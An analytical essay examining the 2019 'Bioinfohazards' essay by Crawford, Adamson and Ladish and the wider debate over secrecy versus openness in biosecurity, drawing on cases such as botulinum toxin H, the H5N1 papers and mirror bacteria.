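# Spiracular on the costs of secrecy and openness in biosecurity

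## The essay and the dangers of sharing that it accepts

Biosecurity is the work of protecting people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms, whether an outbreak starts naturally, through a laboratory accident or deliberately. People in the field often learn things that could help someone start an outbreak, and they have to decide what to publish, what to tell a few colleagues and what to keep to themselves. *Bioinfohazards*, an essay by Megan Crawford, Finan Adamson and Jeffrey Ladish, is about that decision. It appeared on 17 September 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and in risks from technology. It also appeared on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, including preventing global catastrophes. The LessWrong post came from the account of Spiracular, a pseudonymous writer,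 but its byline names Crawford, Adamson and Ladish.

Spiracular gave one of the reasons for writing Crawford, Adamson and Ladish's essay in the comments on the EA Forum's copy. Several conversations about disease at in-person EA gatherings had ended early or turned into long discussions of "infohazards", even when Spiracular took care. This is one person's recollection, without a count of the conversations, and the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis offered a different explanation in the same thread. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish also had a practical interest in getting people to talk, as they were helping to organise a biosecurity summit for February 2020 that would bring together biologists, policymakers and biohackers (people who do biology outside the usual institutions).

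LessWrong curated the essay, promoting it to a wider readership, because the curator had not seen a concrete summary of the risks of secrecy before. A reader later nominated it for the site's *2019 Review*, saying that the pandemic had made it important in retrospect. It did not finish in the top fifteen of the 116 posts that 88 voters judged.

### Three terms

The central term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone cause it. Bostrom catalogued these harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits of sharing, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to withhold it.

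Deciding whether to share knowledge is hard in biology because so much of it is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both protection and harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create a more dangerous form of the virus they study. Publication might help people who want a weapon as well as those who want a defence. Most of the group think it is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

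This is the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the outcome tends to depend on whoever is most mistaken. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if five researchers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful paper safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. With ten equally careful researchers, it is about 65%.

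This calculation assumes that the five people make mistakes independently. If they would all make the same mistake, for instance because they trust the same flawed review, the chance falls back to 10%. Real groups presumably lie somewhere between. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when any one member of a group can spoil a good initiative. If any one of five people can end a harmless conversation by calling its subject hazardous, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the conversation ends 41% of the time. The curse can therefore cause too much silence as well as too much publication, depending on whether one person alone can stop a discussion or publish.

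### Ideas, details and the people who receive them

Crawford and colleagues sort the dangers of sharing by what passes from one person to another and by who receives it. What passes may be a new idea or the details for carrying one out, a division that matches Bostrom's "idea hazard" and "data hazard". The recipient may be a bad actor, who intends harm, or a careless actor, who causes it through poor judgement or poor safety practice. The authors illustrate each combination with an invented case:

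| | Bad actor | Careless actor |
|---|---|---|
| **New idea** | A terrorist reads a paper about weaknesses in a town's water supply and plans an attack. | One researcher publishes a deliberately vague warning; a second, also meaning well, works out the specifics in print. |
| **Details** | A weapons programme uses published information to recreate an extinct virus. | A laboratory assistant copies a technique she heard about at a conference and misses the original paper's safety condition. |

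The top left cell rests on the claim that biosecurity researchers are likely to come up with many more dangerous ideas than attackers, who may find it hard to think of new methods. The authors argue that these researchers are often better educated or more creative than most attackers, and that there are probably many more of them. Bostrom's notion of an attention hazard strengthens the point. A hostile person has to search through a vast number of possible ways of doing harm, and a defender's list of the worst weaknesses shortens that search even if every item on it is already public.

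The authors apply this claim to both small groups and state weapons programmes. It is plausible for small groups but weaker for a state programme, which can employ its own trained scientists. This is also the only one of the four cells for which they give no real example. Such cases may be rare, or the people who know of them may have good reason to keep quiet, and it is difficult to tell which from outside.

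Details matter to a bad actor who wants to cause harm but lacks the means. Crawford and colleagues hold that technical knowledge has long been a bottleneck for weapons programmes, especially those that are poorly funded or run by terrorists. They also hold that better DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are making knowledge, more than practical skill, the main limit on attackers. Lewis agrees at least on the direction of change. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), which the essay recommends, Lewis, Millett and colleagues write that biological information is increasingly the main security concern, ahead of biological materials.

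Careless people can cause harm without intending to. A new idea may reach someone who is able and inclined to try it but would never have thought of it, and who mistakes a colleague's tentative plan for a good one. Sharing details carries another risk, because a method spreads more easily than the cautions that came with it. The authors expect more of this as equipment gets cheaper and laboratories open outside universities. Their real-world example is a biohacker who injected himself with an agent meant to increase muscle growth. They think he probably encouraged others to take risks. The chief executive of a biotechnology company did later inject himself with an untested herpes treatment, but the link between the two cases is the authors' inference.

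A prominent warning beside a method may protect a careless reader but does nothing against a hostile one, so the same paper can need both a stronger warning for careless readers and the omission of details that hostile readers could use. Checking only the first recipient doesn't help much either. The authors describe a "second-degree" risk, in which details pass through someone harmless, such as a journalist whose job rewards spreading them, before they reach a person who will misuse them.

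### The rabbit virus in New Zealand

The essay's real example of a careless actor who receives an idea involves a virus that kills rabbits. Rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which New Zealand officials then called rabbit calicivirus disease, began to spread there in 1997, after the government had refused an application to import the virus for pest control. Crawford and colleagues, who report that authorities believe farmers smuggled it in, are troubled that someone acting alone could successfully release a banned disease agent.

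The official record supports this outline. *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), by New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, dates the refusal to 2 July 1997 and attributes the illegal import to a "person or persons unknown". *Emerging infectious diseases in an island ecosystem*, a paper on diseases in New Zealand, gives August 1997 for the first detection and Australia as the probable source. An *Otago Daily Times* report from the time, "1997: Rabbit-killing virus released", describes roadblocks around the first infected farms and many farmers rejoicing at the news. The claim that farmers imported the virus remains an inference, but there is better evidence that they helped spread it. The Commissioner found that many normally law-abiding rural people had received and spread the virus before government agencies discovered it.

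The refusal that the smugglers overrode was narrower than the essay suggests. Crawford and colleagues write that the authorities reviewed the virus and decided it was a bad idea. According to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, the deciding official, P. J. O'Hara, concluded that the risks to humans and other species were not in themselves reasons to keep the virus out. He refused because scientists did not understand well how the disease spread, nobody could be confident that it would control rabbits, and the applicants' plan for managing it was inadequate. Zheng, Napier and colleagues (2002), in *Detection of RNA of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus*, later reported that rabbit numbers had returned to high levels in some areas. This gives O'Hara's doubts some support, although an immunologist had warned in 1997 that an illegal release in the wrong season would itself reduce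 the virus's chances of success.

The part information played is less clear. The essay lists the case under careless actors who get an idea they did not previously have, but New Zealand's farmers had had this idea for years. Their government had funded research on the virus for more than six years. In October 1995 the virus escaped from an Australian quarantine station and had a major effect on rabbit numbers on the mainland. In May 1996 an official advisory group sent an information kit to every secondary school and public library in New Zealand. The Commissioner judged that the kit probably had "very little" effect on the outcome, except that it may have helped landowners weigh the risks for themselves and so decide to take part.

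He put far more weight on money and expectations. Over eighteen years the cost of controlling rabbits had moved from the taxpayer to the farmer, and by 1991/92 about 72% of properties in the severely infested areas were running cash deficits. Over the same period, ministers and research funders kept signalling that they favoured a biological control. So the case is good evidence that a few determined people can defeat an official refusal, but it only weakly supports the claim that spreading an idea did the damage. It also fits the unilateralist's curse imperfectly, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, and these farmers had their livelihoods at stake.

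### The smallpox genome and later technology

Outside the grid, the authors add a category for information that is harmless when published but becomes dangerous later. Their example is the genome of the virus that causes smallpox, a disease that vaccination wiped out. By their account, the genome went online before anyone could build an organism from a written sequence, so publishing it was not particularly dangerous at the time. DNA synthesis then became cheap, and a capable attacker could now use the same file. They ask anyone about to publish to consider whether the information might be dangerous in five, ten or a hundred years, and to weigh that against its usefulness and the chance that it will soon come out anyway.

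The technology has indeed changed. In 2016, scientists reconstructed horsepox, a virus harmless to humans, from DNA they had ordered by mail, as Matheson reported in *Taming "information hazards" in synthetic biology research*. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) treats that work as an instructive example of an information hazard, because the published methods led to media coverage that explained the implications to anyone who had missed them. The paper leaves open whether the benefits justified the risks.

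There is no comparable evidence that anyone has rebuilt smallpox. Crawford and colleagues say it may already have happened in secret, which nobody can check. They also call DNA printing "cheap and easy to use", but add a few lines later that an attacker would need sufficient know-how and technology. That qualification is needed, since the people who reconstructed horsepox were specialists.

The horsepox work also complicates the category, because the old genome became more dangerous partly through better machines and partly through a further publication. The horsepox researchers could know that the genome was already public, but whoever released it could hardly have foreseen their paper, which seems to put more of the burden on the person who publishes later. A reviewer who judges each paper without asking what it adds to everything already in print will tend to underrate the risk.

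### Idea inoculation and the other half of the calculation

The essay's remaining danger is idea inoculation, in which a poor first presentation of an idea makes people dismiss better versions later. This can happen without any misuse. The authors warn that if the first people to propose limits on publishing risky research lack the standing to be taken seriously, having no effect may be the best they can hope for, because the proposal itself may become disreputable. In one of their invented cases, a biologist promises a huge advance within two years and turns out to be a fraud, and funders then abandon a field where others are doing sound work.

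This doesn't fit Bostrom's definition well, because the definition covers only true information and the fraud's promise was false. The essay connects it to attention hazard in a footnote. Bostrom's signalling hazard seems closer, in which able researchers avoid a subject because cranks have made it embarrassing to be associated with. Idea inoculation is also an odd argument for keeping quiet, because if careful people say nothing, someone less careful will present the idea first.

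Crawford and colleagues take all of these dangers seriously, but hold that a person must also weigh the value of the information to good actors, meaning anyone who would use it to prevent or reduce harm, such as a vaccine researcher or a regulator. They complain that people in the EA community overlook this value, sometimes even when the information is already available, and they describe five ways in which secrecy itself does harm.

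## What secrecy costs, according to the essay

### Lost progress and the bird flu papers

Crawford and colleagues first argue that secrecy slows progress. Defenders cannot prepare for a threat they have never heard of, and researchers who cannot exchange ideas are slower to build defences. In one of the essay's invented cases, someone learns that a newly discovered virus is more dangerous than people thought but keeps quiet for fear of inspiring a weapon, so laboratories working with the virus keep their old safety procedures. In another, the public never hears about a risk, so politicians do not fund defences against it.

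All the examples under this heading are invented, but a real case the authors list under siloing fits better here. By 2011, two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The authors write that the American and Dutch governments "banned" publication of the methods, and that publishing them could have helped other scientists develop a vaccine.

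The governments' actions were milder. A US advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended against publishing the full methods. Lewis and colleagues note that the Dutch government tried to use export controls. The board endorsed publication after the researchers briefed it and clarified their manuscripts, and the papers appeared in May and June 2012, according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, a report by the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. The dispute therefore delayed the papers by some months. Crawford and colleagues mention that the Americans reversed "the ban", but a reader could easily miss that the work had been in print for seven years. Crawford and colleagues give no evidence that the delay held up a vaccine.

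### Dangerous work that nobody stops

Secrecy can also protect dangerous research from objections. A laboratory, or even a whole field, may get used to a risk that outsiders would find unacceptable. Ethics boards, lawmakers and the police exist partly to step in in such cases, but they can't object to work they never hear about. According to the essay, people also underestimate informal checks, such as a friend raising a concern the researcher hadn't thought of.

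Spiracular's example of an informal check, which they call a "real almost-example", is a conversation that took place before the famous 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of combining DNA from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) establishes that the year was 1971 and the student involved was Janet Mertz; the essay gives the year as 1972 and her name as Janet Metz. Mertz was a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. In June 1971, on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, she told the class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz, who had not seriously considered this risk before, told him she would not go ahead.

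With the name and date corrected, the story still supports the essay's point, because an outsider noticed a risk that the laboratory had not thought through. However, Mertz was talking to a room of specialists, so the story supports speaking freely to colleagues but is little evidence either way about publishing. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* warning about such experiments. They never sent it because they feared that the laboratory's director, James Watson, would retaliate. Better rules about information hazards would not have removed that fear.

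The other example is the Rajneeshee case, in which members of a religious commune in Oregon poisoned people with *Salmonella* in 1984. According to the essay, the true source came to light only when a leader of the group publicly raised concerns about one of its members and asked for an investigation of their laboratory. This is good evidence that investigators may need an insider's help. But the poisoners were hiding a crime, and would have hidden it whatever biosecurity researchers thought about openness. The leader also spoke up after people had fallen ill, so the disclosure helped solve the crime but did not prevent it.

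### Siloing, recruitment and the Streisand effect

Information siloing means dividing knowledge so that no participant sees what the whole work produces. Laboratories increasingly automate their work or outsource it in pieces, and biotechnology companies keep their results private until they have a patent. The authors worry that a customer could make something dangerous by ordering a series of steps that each look harmless, so that no worker would have a reason to refuse.

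This mechanism is plausible, but the examples mostly show lax control of materials, because the senders themselves did not know what they were sending. In one example, a US military laboratory accidentally sent anthrax to many other laboratories. The authors add that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, has made similar mistakes. Pollack and Cobb report that in 2014, CDC staff accidentally sent live anthrax to three laboratories, potentially exposing 84 workers, and another CDC laboratory shipped a flu sample that it had contaminated with H5N1.

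The *Guardian* newspaper's order of part of the smallpox genome comes closer. A DNA company sold the piece and delivered it to a residential address without knowing what the customer wanted it for. But the company had to know the sequence to make it, and could have compared it with the published genome, so this looks mainly like a failure of screening.

Secrecy can also keep people and money out of a field, because newcomers struggle to find information, funders and mentors. The authors imagine a talented biology graduate who sees no effective altruists discussing the worst risks, decides that they do not take the long-term future seriously, and works on something else. As a real example, they cite a paper by Wurtz, Grobusch and Raoult for the claim that laboratories give up valuable research on pathogens because regulation makes it expensive. But that loss comes from regulation, and a laboratory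 could face it in a completely open field. The example also fits poorly with the authors' complaint that oversight bodies hear too little to intervene.

The Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it, is named after Barbra Streisand's effort to remove photographs of her house from a public collection. Before that, only one or two people had shown any interest in them. The authors think it likely that more people know the smallpox genome is public because of attempts to suppress it than because they went looking for it, though they have no figures. Lewis and colleagues make a stronger case, arguing that a public dispute about whether something should have been published publicises the thing itself, reveals to bad actors which approaches experts fear, and gives notoriety to people who want it.

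This is a reason not to suppress information late and publicly. Someone who quietly decides to withhold information before publication avoids most of the problem. Public warnings can have the same effect even when nobody is suppressing anything. Lewis and colleagues report that al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme after learning that the United States was worried about bioterrorism.

### The argument as three premises

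The case against secrecy depends on three claims, which the authors do not set out formally:

1. Defenders need the information to prevent or reduce harm.
2. The people who hold it cannot identify all the defenders who need it.
3. Secrecy deprives defenders of more than it deprives attackers.

If all three are true of a piece of information, keeping it secret makes people less safe. The essay's real examples only modestly support the claim that defenders need the information. The essay omits a much better example, in which secrecy kept other scientists from finding a mistake.

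### Botulinum toxin H

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case of an attack. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, reported what seemed to be a new type of the toxin, from a baby with botulism. In their mouse tests, none of the antitoxins for the seven known types neutralised it. They called it type H, the first new type in more than forty years. In a companion paper, *Molecular characterization of a novel botulinum neurotoxin type H gene*, Dover, Barash and colleagues (2014) reported that the toxin's gene differed substantially from the seven known ones.

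Both papers appeared in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* without the genetic sequence. Arnon had asked to omit it because no antitoxin seemed to work, and the editors waived their usual rule. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use* that they knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had cut data from a publication for security reasons. The journalist Helen Branswell reported that the journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed. According to WKNO FM (2013), the journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, said when asked that his understanding was that people developing countermeasures would have access in the meantime.

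NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), an investigation that drew on internal emails, found that the CDC first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011. In May 2012 Arnon met officials from the CDC, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Defense and the FBI. Leonard Smith, an army scientist who was there, recalled that everyone from the government wanted the strain to test the stockpiled treatments. That September an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that he had run out of ways to engage with him and might "simply declare defeat". The CDC did not receive the strain until January 2014.

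Researchers outside government also failed to get the sequence. Andreas Rummel, who studies the toxin in Germany, told NPR that when he asked for it, Arnon suggested he search the web for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel said even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied the bacterium and its toxins for thirty years in a high-security laboratory, also asked without success. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) objected to the omission and doubted the discovery. He questioned whether Arnon's team had checked that their antitoxins worked, and thought the published results pointed to a hybrid of types A and F.

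The government had not asked for this secrecy. An editorial in the journal said officials had approved the papers with the sequence left out, but Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the US health department that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no power to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. One laboratory had made the decision, so the case resembles the form of the unilateralist's curse that leads to too much secrecy.

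Once other scientists had the strain, they found that existing antitoxin worked. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported the result that December, less than a year after the strain reached the CDC. The full study, by Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin, followed in June 2015. It found that type A antitoxin completely neutralised the toxin in mice and in nerve cells, and that the gene looked like a hybrid of A and F. Maslanka told CIDRAP that the California team might have used an older and weaker antitoxin, though she called this a guess. Later work on antibodies still treated part of the toxin as new, so Arnon's team was more clearly wrong about treatment than about novelty.

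For more than two years, US officials could not rule out that they had no treatment for the toxin, even though an effective one was already in their stockpile. If Arnon's team had been right, the delay would have been more serious, because other laboratories would have started work on a new antitoxin years late. Defenders needed access in either case, which strongly supports the first premise.

The case is weaker support for publishing everything. The CDC lacked the living strain, a physical material, and testing an antitoxin didn't require making the strain or the sequence public. NPR found that one of the journal's reviewers thought the risk of misuse outweighed the value of releasing the sequence immediately, and advised the team to wait a year or two and then publish in full. Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity advisory board, praised the decision to warn the public while leaving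 out the sequence. But he argued that Arnon's department should have passed on the strain sooner and shared the sequence confidentially, CIDRAP reported. Other scientists eventually had to work out the sequence again themselves.

### Whether the right people can be told privately

In a 2018 comment on the EA Forum, a year before the essay appeared, Gregory Lewis disputed the claim that defenders are hard to identify. He argued that in biology, the people who matter for reducing a given risk are usually few and known: particular academics, parts of government, and some civil society groups. Telling them privately, he argued, would bring most of the benefit of publication with much less risk. He also thought most people choosing what to work on could decide from general, less hazardous information. Since it is easier to publish a secret than to make published information secret again, he would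 at least try private disclosure first.

The last point seems logically right to me, but the botulinum case shows how much depends on who holds the information.

Everyone knew who the defenders were, and they asked Arnon for the strain in person, but he still did not send it. David Relman, an advisory board member who wrote an editorial alongside the botulinum papers, also saw a gap in the system. CIDRAP reported his argument that policymakers in the H5N1 dispute had no way to share information with a limited group short of classifying it.

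Lewis's comment also leaves open how someone who holds the information would choose critics to check it. Johnson and Rummel both suspected a hybrid before the CDC confirmed one, but a scientist who is sure of a discovery has little reason to consult the people most likely to doubt it. Telling only a list of people who need to know also requires the holder to recognise the hazard. Mertz described her plans to a class, and Pollack saw a danger that she had not seriously considered.

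So Lewis is probably right that defenders are often identifiable, at least for a recognised problem in an established field. The essay's claim is stronger when the hazard is unfamiliar or when the useful contribution might come from someone new.

### What attackers lose

The claim that secrecy hurts defenders more than attackers is the weakest of the three. Crawford and colleagues support it with a hypothetical case in which defenders avoid discussing a dangerous scenario, attackers think of it anyway, and nobody has prepared. The example works only if attackers can think of the idea themselves. But Crawford and colleagues also claim that researchers have many more dangerous ideas than attackers do. If so, silence keeps many of those ideas from people who would never have had them.

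Which effect is larger depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues reason that if the likely attackers are few and highly capable, defenders can share easily discovered hazards widely, since the attackers probably know them already. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may be unable to reach even an easy insight alone. In a 2018 comment, Lewis makes the same point about ordinary criminals and terrorists, who may miss what seems obvious to an expert but could still learn it from someone else.

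The claim probably holds for botulinum toxin H. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone make a dangerous weapon, but Smith told NPR he did not know whether Arnon's fears were justified. Lewis and colleagues judge that the worst outcome was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, and that the balance may favour at least limited disclosure. Their judgement does not extend to hazards that could start a pandemic, where the harm done by a single capable attacker might outweigh a great deal of help to defenders.

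### "The Weapon of Openness"

In "The Weapon of Openness", the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a more ambitious argument against secrecy. He argued that secret organisations decay over time because they escape the outside criticism that would expose their mistakes and corruption. The botulinum case looks like a small example, since one laboratory's error persisted for as long as the laboratory controlled the evidence.

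Lewis wrote the main reply when someone posted Kantrowitz's essay on the EA Forum. He pointed out that organizations that work in secret by default have lasted for decades, and the states they belong to have lasted for centuries. Some of these organizations have led their fields. The US National Security Agency, for example, probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before it appeared in the open literature. He also thought that early nuclear scientists may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead over its rivals by withholding some of their results.

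The person who had posted the essay answered that Kantrowitz would treat the Manhattan Project as a short-term success under the pressure of war, which does not show that a permanently secret body can stay healthy. The National Security Agency is a better counterexample. Lewis accepted that, other things being equal, secret organisations reason worse and are more prone to corruption, but he said nobody had shown that these problems get steadily worse. Both agreed that whether they do was probably the central uncertainty. If the harms of secrecy stay roughly constant, an organisation can tolerate them for as long as the benefits are larger.

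A secret organisation's survival is limited evidence either way, since it can hide its failures as well as its discoveries. A large agency can also employ rival teams to check one another's work in secret, whereas the scientists best placed to check Arnon's result worked outside his laboratory. His laboratory could get something important wrong without decades of decay, because no one outside had the strain needed to repeat a doubtful test.

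## Whether fear of information hazards silences useful discussion

Crawford and colleagues end by saying that their own community, effective altruism (EA), has "sometimes erred too much" towards shutting down discussions of biology by turning them into discussions of information hazards. A few cases would be enough to make that true. The case against secrecy depends on the stronger claim that worry about information hazards is a main reason people in EA say so little about biology, and that the missing conversations would have been worth having. This is hard to check from inside a conversation, because a person who calls a subject hazardous can also say that explaining why would be hazardous.

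### Lewis's objection and Spiracular's reply

Gregory Lewis replied in the comments on the EA Forum. He agreed with the essay about which topics are riskier to discuss, and offered a second opinion to anyone unsure about sharing something. But he disagreed about the cause of the silence, writing that the main motive for discretion is often, "perhaps usually", something other than information hazards.

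Part of Lewis's explanation is that the field is old and crowded. EA's concerns about AI differ in kind from mainstream concerns such as algorithmic bias, but he thought its biosecurity concerns differed mainly in scale, since most measures that would help against a catastrophic outbreak also help against a small one. Experienced people have therefore worked on the same problems for decades. Lewis had three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, and he described himself as about average in credentials and well below average in experience at most of the expert meetings he attended. He allowed that some of this might be needless credentialism, but he still expected others to have had most of the easy ideas already.

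Lewis also worried about politics. Some subjects, such as better oversight of dual-use research, are fairly safe to discuss but still delicate because powerful groups have interests in them. A newcomer who blunders can discredit the idea (what the essay calls idea inoculation) and the wider EA community. The blunder can also embarrass established experts who have gone "out on a limb" to support EA's work. A good idea in biosecurity usually has no effect until the relevant experts support it, so he advised people to build up their knowledge and contacts first.

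Spiracular granted much of this and admitted underrating the political side. But in the conversations Spiracular remembered, people had explicitly cited "infohazards" as the reason for stopping. The concern was sometimes genuine and relevant, but in other cases it seemed closer to a reflex. Spiracular thought many EAs and rationalists understood the infohazard "meme" better than they understood anything about the subject. If this kept happening, it would damage EA's reputation too.

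Spiracular also doubted that a mature, bureaucratic field is necessarily competent, and suggested testing this by asking whether Lewis or his talented friends, when they have a good idea that someone could realistically carry out, usually discover that somebody has already tried it. If they don't, Spiracular wanted to know where the good ideas get stuck. Spiracular acknowledged a personal stake in the answer. Spiracular had a bachelor's degree related to biology, pursued biosecurity as a time-consuming hobby alongside a career in analysis, and found the emphasis on credentials alienating.

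Lewis replied that the suggestion was partly right. In "a fair few cases" he had found his idea already in the literature, or colleagues had told him that people were trying everything he would have wanted. He didn't think the good ideas had run out, but he expected much of EA's contribution to come from shifting the balance of existing work. When an obvious improvement hadn't happened, it was usually because the idea was hard to implement. A policy proposal needs support from officials, scientists or companies with little time and long-standing quarrels. A new technology needs an expensive laboratory, and then support from many of the same people. Outsiders could still contribute ideas, especially if insiders helped to advance them.

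Spiracular said this helped explain why people see support from insiders as the bottleneck. It also suggested that some of the best opportunities might lie in supporting collaboration among people who already had experience and standing.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts that neither Spiracular nor Lewis had checked, such as how often the word "infohazard" ends a conversation, why professionals keep quiet, and how many newcomers' ideas turn out to be old. Both accounts could be accurate, since Spiracular was talking about in-person EA gatherings and Lewis mostly about professional work. Other questions are matters of judgement, such as how much risk of embarrassing EA's allies is acceptable in order to let enthusiastic amateurs take part.

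Different causes of silence need different remedies. Clear guidance about hazards, which the essay tries to provide, would help a nervous amateur at an EA meetup but do little for a policy proposal that no official has time to read. Lewis's explanation also supports silence less than it may seem to. If people keep quiet mainly to protect relationships, talking would put their standing at risk more than the public's safety, and an outsider who hears only "infohazard" can't tell which of the two is being protected.

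### Later testimony from people in the field

In 2023 a biosecurity researcher raised the problem again on the EA Forum, with more attention to its effects on careers and policy. Senior people disagreed about what counted as an information hazard, and they found it hard to correct a junior colleague without spreading the information further. The researcher's funder, Open Philanthropy, had great influence over who entered EA biosecurity, and its staff were unusually cautious and short of time. Junior people therefore deferred to conclusions whose reasoning they had never seen. Many settled on a short list of approved projects, such as protective equipment or germicidal ultraviolet light. The researcher had started working on protective equipment this way.

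The post used that equipment to show why it matters when advocates leave out their reasons. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, at an optimistic $500 each, would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so replacing them would cost roughly $8 billion a year, not counting storage. A government would want to know what kind of pandemic could justify the expense, which is what advocates feel least able to discuss.

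One commenter thought advocates rarely need to describe a deliberate attack, because natural pandemics or laboratory accidents are reason enough for most of these policies, including stockpiles of protective equipment. This approach may work with officials, but it means advocates give a reason other than the one that motivated them, and it doesn't help donors compare engineered pandemics with other risks.

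The philosopher David Thorstad ran into the second problem when he examined whether effective altruists exaggerate biological risk. He wrote that senior EAs had refused to give him details and had rejected his suggestion that they ask a government health agency or the CIA to assess their concerns independently. One of them told him they understood why he could not believe them. Another commenter, who had helped write guidance on information hazards for discussion groups, doubted that it was worth spreading scenarios detailed enough to persuade such a sceptic. That may be right, but it means that people outside a small circle have to take a claim about priorities on trust.

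Lewis also got some support in the comments. A grantmaker wrote that the field was opaque for several reasons unrelated to hazards, including the time it takes to publish and the need to protect relationships with donors. The post's claim of a "backlash" against EA also seems weakly supported. When a reader later asked for examples, the person who replied listed some published criticism but declined to call it a backlash.

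The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, itself part of the EA movement, put the question to a somewhat broader group. Its *Anonymous answers* contains replies from 11 mid-career or senior people in government, foundations, universities and companies, only some of whom identify with EA. Four wanted more openness, two leaned towards caution, and five gave mixed or mainly procedural advice, though this sorting is rough. One of the five was annoyed by colleagues who find a frightening paper and publish an explanation of how to misuse it, but also by being unable to talk about important issues.

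Two of the experts who wanted more openness described obstacles in their own work. One had struggled even to define the problem because colleagues wouldn't say what it was. The other said that a few people had gained a great deal of power by controlling information, and that these people were wrong too often, on subjects the expert could check, to justify such trust. Both experts were established professionals, so Lewis's point about inexperienced newcomers doesn't explain their complaints.

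A third expert described a more concrete problem. Companies that sell DNA have to judge whether an order is dangerous, but the expert said the government tells them about only some of the sequences it is worried about. As in the botulinum case, the defenders are easy to identify but still do not get the information.

One expert who favored caution pointed out that in the early 1940s, the very possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. This expert would disclose information publicly only when there was no other way to reach the intended audience. Another of the 11 thought that vivid stories about garage-built plagues were more likely to inspire an attacker than a dull account of how long the work takes and how often it fails. Similarly, a commenter on Crawford and colleagues' essay had noticed that near-future science fiction often describes attacks clearly and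 may inspire a poorly educated attacker more than a technical discussion would. If so, when careful people stay silent, the public still hears about the subject through the more exciting accounts.

These are the opinions of a small, self-selected group. 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy, and the most cautious experts may be the least willing to give an interview. The four-to-two split is therefore weak evidence of what the profession thinks.

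### Mirror bacteria

In one case, people withheld a warning about mirror bacteria, released it later, and left a fairly detailed record. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Many biological molecules come in a left-handed or right-handed form, like gloves, and living things recognise one another partly by that shape. Immune systems and natural predators might therefore fail to stop a mirror bacterium. Nobody has made one, and most experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

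The idea had been public for a long time. According to Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, chemists at Purdue University were the first to raise the alarm, with a brief warning in 1992. *Wired* wrote about the danger again in 2010. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay from December 2024, reports that the geneticist George Church at first told *Wired* that mirror pathogens could not infect people. Neither warning had much effect. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had attended.

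That same year Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity risks, including this one. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears over dinner to David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who had written the editorial on botulinum toxin H, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists and immunologists he consulted.

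Five months after that dinner, a blogger published a thought experiment in which a company engineers a mirror-image microbe for harmless reasons, and the microbe escapes and causes a disaster. Biosecurity experts considered the post an information hazard, and the blogger removed it at their request.

Meanwhile, the private group grew. Through late 2023 and early 2024, its members asked experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. They then briefed the White House, US science funders, the British and Singaporean governments and the United Nations. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists made their concerns public in the journal *Science* with Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), *Confronting risks of mirror life*, alongside a 299-page technical report. The blogger restored the old post the same day, explaining that people in the field now agreed it was better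 to discuss the issue openly.

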